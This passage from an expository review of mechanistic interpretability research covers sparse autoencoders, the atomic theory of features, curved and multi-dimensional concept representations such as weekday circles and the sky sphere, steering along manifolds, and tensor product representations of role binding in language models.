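Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn such directions without any labels. Each SAE has an encoder, which computes the strengths z from an activation f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(f − b)))

f̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts both matrices and the constant vector b to reduce the squared distance between f and f̂ across millions of activations. Some versions replace TopK with a penalty on the size of z. The columns of W_dec are the learned storage directions, the rows of W_enc are the learned probes, and each pair is a "feature". Researchers usually name a feature after the texts on which its strength is highest.

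Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic had released that year. They found features for San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin, lithium, immunology and function calls in code. The most famous feature was for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic, it responded to mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and such features also responded to images. Anthropic briefly offered the public Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with the bridge feature amplified.

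*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the bridge feature's name fits only its strongest activations, because most of the time that the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

A more basic objection is that the features depend on how the SAE was trained. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features if they start from different random weights. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, which is the set of features that an SAE learns. Templeton and colleagues found a broad San Francisco feature in a small dictionary. In a larger one, features for Alcatraz and the Presidio appeared near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers call this feature splitting, and in some cases no feature for the broad concept remains. If activations are sums of a fixed set of concept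 directions, one would expect every good dictionary to contain the same ones.

### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues argue that these results are compatible with a fixed set of directions, which they call atoms. Their theory starts from the single postulate that f(x) = Az(x) holds exactly, with at most K atoms active in any text. The atoms must also be distinct enough that no weighted sum of up to 2K of them comes close to cancelling. Otherwise, two different sets of atoms could produce the same activation. The three directions at 120 degrees meet this condition if only one concept is active at a time.

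Their uniqueness theorem assumes that texts are varied enough for every combination of K atoms to occur, at many different strengths. Under that assumption, no other dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly can describe every text with fewer than K features. If such a dictionary has fewer features in total than there are atoms, it must use at least 2K of them for some text.

For example, someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree" for the pair. This saves a word when the two appear together, but describing a tree on its own then takes "sidewalktree" plus another invented word, "nosidewalk". The vocabulary is no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and the description of a lone tree is longer.

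The theorem does not show that atoms exist, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could count as evidence against the postulate. The theorem also does not rule out different dictionaries that are larger than the set of atoms and use K or more features per text.

Real SAEs are probably smaller than the full set of atoms and reproduce activations only approximately. Under the theory's "recovery principle", such an SAE will still find the most common atoms in its training data if it has a suitable sparsity setting and a nearly optimal fit. Specifically, an SAE with m features finds every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. The principle also requires that, for any two atoms, the data include enough texts with one and not the other. Another theorem relaxes this condition for hierarchies, such as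 when a text about dogs is always also about pets.

The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom appears with frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only as the square root of m. Simulated SAEs recovered a much larger share. The researchers used AI to prove the final versions of the theorems and published proofs verified by Lean, a proof-checking program.

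On this account, two SAEs can differ because each finds only some of the atoms, and the rest of their features are mixtures. The theory makes three predictions:

- Many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both.
- Large enough SAEs should contain both broad features and the narrower ones beneath them.

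### Testing the atomic theory

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These models turn a whole text into a single vector, typically for search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on embeddings of about 90 million texts, and counted two features as the same if their storage directions had a cosine of at least 0.7.

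In the dictionaries of 4,096 features, 73 percent of the Gemini features and 69 percent of the Nemotron features had a match in all five larger dictionaries. These figures fell to 59 and 64 percent when the small SAEs used the same sparsity setting as the largest, 128 active features per text instead of 32. Match rates were also lower at other dictionary sizes, such as 32,768 features, where 48 percent of the Gemini features and 39 percent of the Nemotron features had a match in both larger dictionaries.

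To test the prediction about training data, the researchers compared SAEs of 16,384 features trained on five selections of text, including one made up of datasets built from Wikipedia and one that excluded them. Between 26 and 59 percent of features matched across any two selections. The principal components of the same embeddings matched at most 15 percent of the time, and usually about 1 percent. But PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because when several components have similar variances, a small change in the data can rotate them a long way.

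The results on hierarchies are harder to interpret. The researchers used words grouped by their first letters, cities grouped by country and continent, and species grouped by taxonomic rank. For each category, they looked for the single feature that best identified its members. Average scores were highest in the two largest dictionaries at every level of all three hierarchies. Some broad features also split and later returned, as the theory predicts. The table shows the share of words in three subgroups that activated the Gemini feature that best identified words beginning with "a".

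| Features in the SAE | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the dip with what they call molecules, which are features that combine several atoms. If an SAE has only one feature for pets, it will learn a mixture that is active for every pet. With two features, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature is active for all pets. With three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately. In the SAE with 2,048 features, the directions for "ab", "ap" and "as" contained a component of the "a" direction, as this explanation requires.

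But the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs used the same sparsity setting as the largest. The researchers conclude that feature splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features per text. That would make splitting a correctable fault of the method, but it also makes the return of broad features at large sizes weaker evidence for atoms than it seemed.

The features an SAE learns still depend on its random starting weights. Two Gemini SAEs that differed only in those weights shared 87 percent of their features at size 4,096 but 54 percent at size 32,768. Under the theory, the overlap would fall because a larger SAE has to find rarer atoms, and common features did persist more often than rare ones. A skeptic could reply that a theory with an unknown and very large number of atoms is compatible with almost any amount of disagreement. Predicting which features will match would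 be a sharper test.

The agreement between dictionaries shows that SAEs find structure present in the embeddings, and that this structure is more stable than critics had suggested. It doesn't show that the same holds for the residual stream of a model that writes text, which Peng and colleagues name as the next thing to test. They also didn't intervene on any model in their experiments. The theory's explanation for curved shapes is that atoms with correlated strengths can trace them out.

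### "And" and "or" from thresholds

If activations are sums of concept directions, a linear probe can compute some logical combinations of concepts. Suppose "can fly" and "hunts" each have strength 0 or 1. Their sum is 2 if an animal does both, 1 if it does only one, and 0 if it does neither, so a probe can compute "and" with a threshold of 1.5 and "or" with a threshold of 0.5. But no threshold on a weighted sum can pick out the animals that do exactly one of the two, for the same reason that a linear probe couldn't find the color of an Othello piece.

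*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) builds a fuller account of categories on this idea. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold that divide the space into two half-spaces. A concept is the region where several attributes hold at once. For example, birds of prey lie where the half-spaces for flying and hunting overlap.

The account draws on formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics in which a concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share. Suppose eagles fly and hunt, doves only fly, and wolves only hunt. The "meet" of the flying animals and the hunting animals contains only eagles. The "join" of two concepts is the narrowest concept that covers both. The join of eagles and doves is "animals that fly", which would also include bats, so a join can be broader than a plain "or". A lattice is an ordering in which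 every pair of concepts has a meet and a join.

Xiong proves that attribute directions with thresholds always produce a lattice, and notes in the proof that this is a standard result once it is settled which objects have which attributes. The result would also hold for random directions, so the evidence about language models has to come from the experiments.

Xiong used WordNet terms from five areas, which were animals, plants, food, events and cognition. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o list attributes for each area and label which terms had them. For each attribute, he fitted a direction and a threshold to the last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. He measured success by the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the correct cases and raises few false alarms. The directions scored 78 to 83 percent for animals, plants and food and 70 to 75 percent for events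 and cognition, against 45 to 50 percent for random directions. This is good evidence that many attributes are linearly readable, although the labels used for scoring came from another language model.

Xiong then used the attributes to infer which categories contain which others, with scores from 57 to 77 percent. The attribute directions beat a simpler method based on averages in every case except plants in Mistral 7B, where they scored 57 percent and the simpler method scored 60.

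The tests of meets and joins are less convincing. Xiong's method ranked the correct WordNet answer higher than the baselines did, and its joins look sensible, with "predator", "animal" and "canine" among the top results for dog and wolf. But the top results for its meet of horse and zebra are horse, pony and stallion, none of which is a zebra. The formula may be part of the problem, because Xiong defines a meet as the region that has all the attributes of both concepts but scores each attribute by the lower of the two concepts' values. For example, "bird" scores high on flying and low on hunting, and "predator" does the reverse. By the definition, their meet should score high on both attributes, but the formula gives it a low score on both.

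The basic idea holds despite these problems, because thresholds on ordinary concept directions can handle combinations of attributes without a special subspace. Word order and roles require something more, since the sum of the directions for "dog", "bites" and "man" is the same whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog.

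## The case that some concepts need curved or multi-dimensional shapes

A sum of directions records each concept as one number, its strength. This suits "tennis", which a text can involve to a greater or lesser degree. A day of the week is different, because it has a value as well as a strength, and its seven values form a cycle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that models store some concepts of this kind in a plane that works as a single unit. They keep the idea that an activation is a sparse sum of parts, but they allow the parts to have more than one dimension:

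f(x) = V₁g₁(x) + V₂g₂(x) + …

Each g is a short list of numbers, such as two coordinates for the day of the week, and each V is a matrix that maps its list into a separate subspace, nearly orthogonal to the others. If every list contains only one number, the formula is again a sum of directions.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model places Monday at angle 0 on a circle of radius 1 and the other days at equal intervals of 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). "Two days later" is a turn of 102.9 degrees, which takes any point (x, y) to

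(−0.22x − 0.97y, 0.97x − 0.22y)

This takes Sunday to (0.62, 0.78), which is Tuesday. The same linear map gives the right answer for all seven days.

On a single axis with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7, adding 2 gives the right day for Monday through Friday, but it gives 8 for Saturday and 9 for Sunday, which match no day. Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday in the week, but this axis puts it as far as possible from Monday. Starting the axis on a different day only moves the break to another pair of consecutive days, because the week is a cycle.

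### When a plane counts as one feature

Any two directions span a plane, so a two-dimensional plot is not evidence that a feature is two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into simpler parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. The latitude and longitude of places might be independent, for example. Dog breeds would never be active together if each breed had its own axis and a text mentioned one breed at a time. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

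Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers measure how close a feature comes to each. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates across all rotations, where mutual information is the number of bits one quantity provides about another. A low value means the feature is close to being two independent features. On the ideal weekday circle, knowing one coordinate narrows the day to at most two candidates, so the index is about 1.95 bits out of the 2.81 needed to identify the day.

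The mixture index is the largest share of the data that fits in one thin band, and a high value suggests parts that don't occur together. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, a thin band can hold at most two of them, or 29 percent, because a straight line crosses a circle at most twice. If seven equally common dog breeds each have their own axis, a thin band could hold six of them, or 86 percent, because all six have the value zero on the seventh axis.

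To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped the features of sparse autoencoders by the cosine similarity of their directions. They reasoned that such an autoencoder, with a limit on active features, would cover a circle with many similar directions instead of using two axes. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the groups for days, months and years of the 20th century formed circles in the right order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined score from the two tests. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The first principal component usually measured intensity and the circle appeared in the next two, so the full shape is more like a cone.

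Few of the other high-scoring groups were interpretable. Engels and colleagues don't know whether interpretable multi-dimensional features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether the search missed them. The two tests are purely statistical, so they cannot show whether a model uses the plane as a unit.

### Changing the day inside the model

The researchers therefore intervened on models doing calendar arithmetic, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, despite its circular representations.

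They reduced the activation at the day's token to five principal components and fitted a linear probe that maps these components to the day's point on a circle. To change Monday to Friday, they moved the activation to Friday's ideal point in the probe's plane and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts, so only two numbers at that position carried information about the day. In early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation with one from a Friday prompt. The effect faded in the middle layers, by which point the model had copied the day to the end of the prompt.

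The circle patch usually worked better than a patch of all five components. But the comparison favors the circle, because the five-component patch left the rest of the original activation in place, and the rest could still contain information about the original day.

The plane that the SAE found in layer 8 of Mistral also worked. It was slightly less effective than the fitted probe at that layer, but it transferred much better to layer 6, where it put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.32 points on the model's scoring scale. The probe from layer 8 had almost no effect there. A plane that works in more than one layer is less likely to be an accident of the fit.

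Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's top answer depended mainly on the angle. But there are only seven possible answers, so the plane would divide into slices even if the model did not represent positions between days. The experiments also don't show that the model adds days by rotating the plane, since it could read the day from the circle and compute the sum another way.

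### Dates, numbers and line lengths

A PCA plot can suggest a circle without showing that a circle fits better than another shape. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compare candidate shapes directly in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. For each shape, they specify how far apart any two values should be, find the linear projection that best reproduces those distances, and score it on held-out data. For example, December 31 and January 1 should be at opposite ends of a line but almost touch on a circle, while in a set of clusters every pair of values should be equally far apart.

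The researchers applied the method to dates, times of day, durations, frequencies and historical events in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Circles, lines and clusters each fit some kinds of expression best, and the results were similar across model families. The best-fitting shape for the same text could also change depending on the question that followed it. Scores for different shapes were often close, so they used repeated significance tests to choose among the shapes.

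Whole numbers increase in order, but their last digits repeat, so 17 is larger than 7 but ends in the same digit. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models represent whole numbers as a generalized helix. One coordinate grows with the number, and four circles, with two coordinates each, repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, for a total of nine dimensions.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by combining angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is the same position as 72 degrees. That position stands for 2, the last digit of 12.

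Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a curve in a task with no cycle, deciding where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve, and attention heads twist the curve to compare this count with the line width. A straight line would work badly because attention heads compare vectors by their dot product. If counts lay along a line, a positive query would always match the largest count best. On a circular arc, the dot product is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is largest when they point in the same direction. If each character is a turn of one degree, a query at 80 degrees matches a count of 80 better than a count of 70 or 90.

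### The night sky as a sphere

The shapes above are one-dimensional, since one number gives the position along them. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a curved surface. They prompted seven open models, with 32 to 235 billion parameters, using 25 templates such as "the closest constellation to X is", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. None of the templates mentioned coordinates. They then predicted each object's position on a sphere from the top eight principal components of the activations, using a linear regression fitted to the other objects.

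In six of the models, all except gpt-oss-120b, the best layers explained 65 to 85 percent of the variance in position, and the median error was 12 to 21 degrees. Random guesses would have a median error of 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

A flat star chart could produce some of the same results, but it has to cut the sky somewhere, so two neighboring stars can end up at opposite edges. Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested whether distances between activations reflected such a cut and found no sign of it. An activation's distance from the sphere's center also did not follow the star's distance from Earth, so the model was not using a three-dimensional map of space. They believe the sphere is the first curved feature of more than one dimension that does not reduce to simpler ones.

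Three linear probes, one for each coordinate, can recover a point's position on a sphere, so the result is compatible with linear readout. The three coordinates form a unit only in that they depend on one another, because their squares must add up to 1.

The result also depends on the prompts. With general prompts about an object's age or discovery, the sphere almost disappeared from the top eight components. Berdnikov and Liokumovich suggest that their prompts bring out which objects texts mention together. That information would raise scores on their test, because leaving out Orion, for example, still leaves Betelgeuse, Rigel and the Orion Nebula in the data. The sphere's role is also unclear. When asked for coordinates directly and allowed to reason, gpt-oss-120b located more than 70 percent of objects to within one degree, even though its sphere was the weakest.

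### The onion code

A circle or a sphere still lies in its own linear subspace, but in 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues described a representation that doesn't. They trained small recurrent networks, which update a single vector as they read, to repeat a sequence of tokens. The networks stored each position in the sequence at a different order of magnitude instead of in a different direction.

Decimal digits work in a similar way. A network could store 3, 7 and 4 on one axis by dividing the second digit by 10 and the third by 100, then adding all three to get 3.74. No direction stands for "the second digit", and no weighted sum can extract it. A reader has to identify the 3, subtract it and multiply the remainder by 10. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

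The onion code contradicts the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis more directly than the weekday circle does, because the positions share a subspace and differ only in scale. But only the smallest networks relied on it alone, while larger ones also had linear representations. Perhaps networks rely on it when they have too few dimensions to give each position its own subspace. The result is evidence that training can produce such a code, but it doesn't establish whether large language models use anything similar.

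### Why training data might produce curves

Alexander Modell and two co-authors (2025) offer a general account of how distances between concepts could become distances between activations. In a simple case, every activation for a concept has length 1, and the dot product of two activations depends only on how far apart the concept's values are. When the values differ by a small amount d, the dot product is about 1 − cd², where c is a constant. The squared distance between the activations is 2 minus twice the dot product, or about 2cd², so the distance is about √(2c) × d.

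Adding up many small steps along the curve gives a length proportional to the difference in value, which the straight-line distance is not. On the weekday circle, the arc from Monday to Thursday is three times as long as the arc from Monday to Tuesday, but the straight line is only 2.25 times as long. On this account, we should compare two values by measuring along the curve.

Dhruva Karkada and colleagues (2026) trace such shapes to symmetries in language. If the chance that two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, the statistics look the same from every starting month. The same reasoning applies to days. Suppose each day has similarity 1 to itself, 0.6 to the days next to it, 0.3 to those two away and 0.1 to those three away. PCA on vectors with these dot products gives two equally important components in which the days form a perfect circle. These components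 account for 72 percent of the variance, and two other pairs account for the rest. A model could therefore learn the circle from word statistics alone, without adding days.

Lucas Prieto and colleagues (2026) start instead from superposition. Interference is an error the model must remove when concepts are unrelated, but it can help when they often appear together. For example, a text that mentions Monday is more likely than most to mention Tuesday. If the directions for the two days overlap, evidence for one raises the value read out for the other, which will often be right. Features arranged to exploit these correlations can form a cycle.

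The two accounts explain why circles would be common, but they also make a circle weaker evidence about reasoning. If correlations in text are enough to produce a circle, we can infer little from its presence about what later layers do with it.

### Steering along the curve

Steering experiments test whether the shape matters. If Monday and Thursday lie on the ideal circle, the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 22 percent of the way from the center to the circle. Steering an activation halfway along this line therefore puts it where weekday activations are not normally found.

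Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved routes at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each correct answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. When the answer is Friday, the model gives some of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs form a loop too. The table shows how well two measures of distance between activations correlate with distance along the output curve.

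| Task | Along the activation curve | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Distance along the curve does better in every task, as we would expect from Modell's account. The difference is largest for ages, which are not cyclic, so curvature also matters for ordinary sequences.

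When Wurgaft and colleagues moved an activation along the curve from one day to another, the probability shifted steadily through the days in between. Moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbors, and sometimes gave unrelated words more probability than any nearby day. The researchers also worked in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve, and the activations they found traced the curved route.

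In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.2-1B represents a continuous quantity, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave the model long lists of numbers drawn from the distribution, and after about 100 numbers its predictions roughly matched the distribution. As the mean went from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curve. Linear probes could identify the mean at every layer, but a probe that separated two neighboring means worked only for means close to them, so no single direction represented the mean over the whole range.

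The researchers then tried to change a mean of 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 moved the mean but made the predictions much too spread out. Following the curve kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. This is a practical advantage, since a vector meant to change one property should not change the others.

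### Seven spokes instead of a ring

In these experiments, the researchers drew the curve themselves, through averages at known values. Weekdays give only seven averages, and the regions between them may not represent anything in the model. Engels and colleagues had noticed that the days lay at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between. But they also found that phrases like "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activations toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted them toward Tuesday, which suggested a continuous representation of time.

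Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested continuity directly. They fitted a ring with Wurgaft and colleagues' method, but steered at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B so most of the model still had to process the changed activation. Their prompts were sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train."

As Gupta and colleagues moved around the ring in equal steps, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. At layer 28 the change was smoother, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to steering so close to the output, which changes the answer almost directly, before later layers can amplify some differences and suppress others. Even with Wurgaft and colleagues' prompts, steering at layer 2 produced the same uneven changes.

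They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 affected layer 28. This sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. The minima extended toward and away from the center of the ring, hence the name "spokes". Earlier work suggests that activations a model normally produces lie in regions of low sensitivity, so the pattern points to seven separate states. But the causes of these regions are not well understood, and part of the pattern comes from the output scores of the weekday words. The pattern weakened but did not disappear when the researchers excluded those words from the measurement.

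Stronger evidence comes from a search for points between the days. The researchers combined 22 clock times with the seven days in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." If the ring represented continuous time, a late hour on Monday should lie well toward Tuesday. But 99.8 percent of the variation due to clock time lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, clock time shifted the angle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the angle about as much as clock times did.

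Steering gave the same result. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the representation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along the early–late direction outside the plane moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

Perhaps the space between two days represents uncertainty about which is correct. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed near one day's spoke. As the odds became more even, the activations' distance from the center fell by 21 to 27 percent.

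Ordinary web text did not fill the gaps either. Activations for the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted the activations for all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this common shift, seven distinct clusters remained.

These findings count against a continuous ring, but the feature could still be two-dimensional, because seven separate points on a circle need a plane and have the separability and mixture scores worked out above. Days are also discrete in ordinary speech, so they are the kind of concept least likely to form a continuous curve. By contrast, the mean in Sarfati and colleagues' experiment can take any value in a range, and Gupta and colleagues suggest testing color, another continuous concept, next.

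### Can one-dimensional features produce the same shapes?

Peng and colleagues argue that curved shapes are compatible with their theory that activations are sums of fixed "atoms", each with a single strength. Suppose the atom for January is strongest in the middle of the month and weakens as the atom for February strengthens, and so on through the year. At the end of the year, December's atom weakens as January's strengthens again, so the list of strengths traces a closed loop even though each strength is an ordinary number.

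For example, they picked 12 month-related features from their largest SAE for Gemini embeddings and measured them on the 366 dates of a leap year. PCA on the features' activation strengths, without their directions, recovered the loop that appears in the full embeddings. The same method with eight features recovered the arrangement of 374 colors. The shapes must therefore have come from correlations between the strengths, not from directions that lie near each other.

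But the researchers chose the features and colors by looking through the data, so this shows what is possible but does not test a prediction. A flat circle is also easy to reproduce, because three directions 120 degrees apart can produce any point in a plane with at most two of them active. As with their other experiments, no intervention shows that any later computation depends on the 12 strengths separately.

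The atomic theory does require that no weighted sum of up to 2K atoms comes close to cancelling, where K is the largest number of atoms active in one text. Any three directions in the same plane have a weighted sum that cancels exactly, so seven weekday atoms cannot all lie in one plane if K is 2 or more. They would have to extend into other dimensions, and the circle would be only their most visible projection. Co-occurrence statistics could produce such an arrangement, as in the example above, where the circle held 72 percent of the variance. A defender of the theory would then have to explain why changing two coordinates was enough to change the day in Engels and colleagues' interventions.

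The spokes seem to suit the atomic view, since a spoke is a direction and the distance along it could be the day's strength. But in the uncertainty experiment, the activations for "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" stayed close to one day's spoke. If the phrase had activated both atoms, their sum would have pointed between the two days. A continuous ring also predicts an intermediate angle, so neither view in its simple form explains the result.

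Those who favor curved shapes also have to explain why so few clear examples have been found, and what the sky sphere contributes in a model that can give much more accurate coordinates when it reasons. Those who favor directions need to predict which features will combine to form a shape and how strong each will be, because otherwise they can fit almost any curve after the fact by adding more one-dimensional features.

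## The case that roles and bindings live in subspaces

"The chef sees the linguist" and "the linguist sees the chef" have the same sum of concept directions, like the earlier sentences about the dog and the man. A network therefore has to record which item fills which role, as well as which items are present. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that it also arises in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 is not 7 − 4, and in logic, where "if P, then Q" is not "if Q, then P".

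One repair is to give every pairing its own direction, so that "chef as subject" and "chef as object" are two more concepts. The alternative is to build the vector for a pairing from a vector for the item and a vector for the role. Paul Smolensky described a way to do this in 1990, called the tensor product representation. Several recent papers argue that language models have learned something close to it.

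### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky's scheme has one set of vectors for fillers (the items) and another for roles. The smallest example needs two of each:

chef = (1, 0), linguist = (0, 1)

subject = (1, 0), object = (0, 1)

To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and arrange the results in a matrix, with a row for each filler number and a column for each role number. This operation is the tensor product, written ⊗. We then add the matrices for all the filler-role pairs in the sentence. The verb is the same in both sentences, so we leave it out of the table, which lists the two rows of each matrix.

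| Sentence | Subject pair | Object pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chef sees the linguist | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| The linguist sees the chef | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 0) | (0, 1), (1, 0) |

The sums differ, so the representation distinguishes the two sentences. To find the subject, we multiply the matrix by the subject vector (1, 0), taking the dot product of each row with it. This step, called unbinding, gives (1, 0), the chef, for the first sentence and (0, 1), the linguist, for the second.

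Unbinding also works when the role vectors are not orthogonal. If the object vector were (1, 1), the matrix for the first sentence would have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by the subject vector would give (1, 1), a mixture of chef and linguist. But the vector (1, −1) has a dot product of 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector, so multiplying the matrix by it gives (1, 0), the chef. The same method separated the overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy" in Garg and colleagues' account of storage and probes. Unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

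### How a role gets its own subspace

An activation is a list of numbers, so we write the matrix out column by column. "The chef sees the linguist" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), and the reverse becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). The first two numbers hold the subject and the last two hold the object. Replacing the subject changes only the first two numbers, so the activation moves within the subject's plane. If each filler had 100 numbers, each role would have a 100-dimensional subspace.

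The tensor product is still a sum of vectors, one per pair, so it is consistent with the claim that activations are sums of directions. It adds the claim that those directions are related, because the chef has the same coordinates in the subject subspace as in the object subspace, and so does the linguist. If every pair had an unrelated direction, we could not use where a model puts "chef as subject", "linguist as subject" and "chef as object" to predict where it puts "linguist as object".

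A trained network has no reason to line up its role subspaces with the individual numbers in its activations. Researchers therefore fit a version that multiplies the list by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b:

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here h is the activation, each f is a filler and each r is its role. W can rotate, stretch and compress the space. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used 64 numbers for each filler and 64 for each role, which makes 4,096 for each product, to describe activations of only 256 numbers.

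Too much compression makes the role subspaces overlap, and in the extreme case no separate subspaces remain. Csordás and colleagues' onion code, which stored 3, 7 and 4 as 3.74, fits the formula perfectly if the digits are the fillers and 1, 0.1 and 0.01 are the roles, but all three positions share one axis. Showing that each role has its own subspace therefore requires working unbinding as well as a good fit to the formula.

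### Fitting the formula to trained networks

McCoy and three co-authors introduced the method for fitting the formula in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018). A researcher chooses the fillers and roles, then gives each input's list of filler-role pairs to a small program called the tensor product encoder. The encoder learns the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that bring its output as close as possible to the network's activation. The researcher then replaces the real activation with the encoder's output and checks whether the network still gives the right answer.

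Zhang and McCoy did this with small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, each from 1 to 20. One half of each network reads the sequence into a single vector, and the other half writes the answer from that vector. When the encoder's vector replaced the network's own, the networks still got the entire answer correct 99.97 percent of the time. On average, the encoder's output explained 94 percent of the variance in the activations (R² = 0.94).

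The choice of roles matters a great deal. McCoy and colleagues compared five schemes on networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. Roles that record a letter's distance from both ends of the list worked almost perfectly in nearly every case. Giving every letter the same role, which is the plain sum again, worked badly except in networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task that doesn't require the original order. Roles defined by a letter's two neighbors also did worse than distances from both ends, even though there were 729 neighbor roles and only 21 distance roles. The method's success therefore doesn't come just from having many numbers to adjust.

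In language models, researchers usually look at the period at the end of a sentence, because it is the first token that can draw on the whole sentence. Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the chef will see the linguist", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The encoder's R² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three text-embedding models. For three language models, it was 0.64 (OLMo-2-13B), 0.71 (Qwen3-8B) and 0.74 (gpt-oss-20b).

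The figures for language models are less impressive than they look. These sentences differ only in their subject, verb and object, so the activation at the period can vary only with those three words. If the activation were the sum of a fixed vector for each word, a well-trained encoder would reach an R² close to 1. The unexplained quarter to a third of the variance must come from imperfect training of the encoder or from interactions between the words, for example if "chef" contributes something different when the verb is "teach". Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is worse at the period because language models, unlike embedding models, aren't trained to summarize a sentence there.

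McCoy and colleagues studied the periods that end sentences in seven language models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma 3 27B. They trained a separate transformer to reconstruct a sentence from the period's activation alone. For simple subject–verb–object sentences, it recovered every word in order at every layer they tested, and it did equally well with the encoder's approximations of those activations. For sentences with varied grammar, it usually reconstructed more than half of them exactly. Roles based on distance from both ends of the sentence fitted these varied sentences much better than roles based on grammar, so the period's activation seems to encode word order more than syntax.

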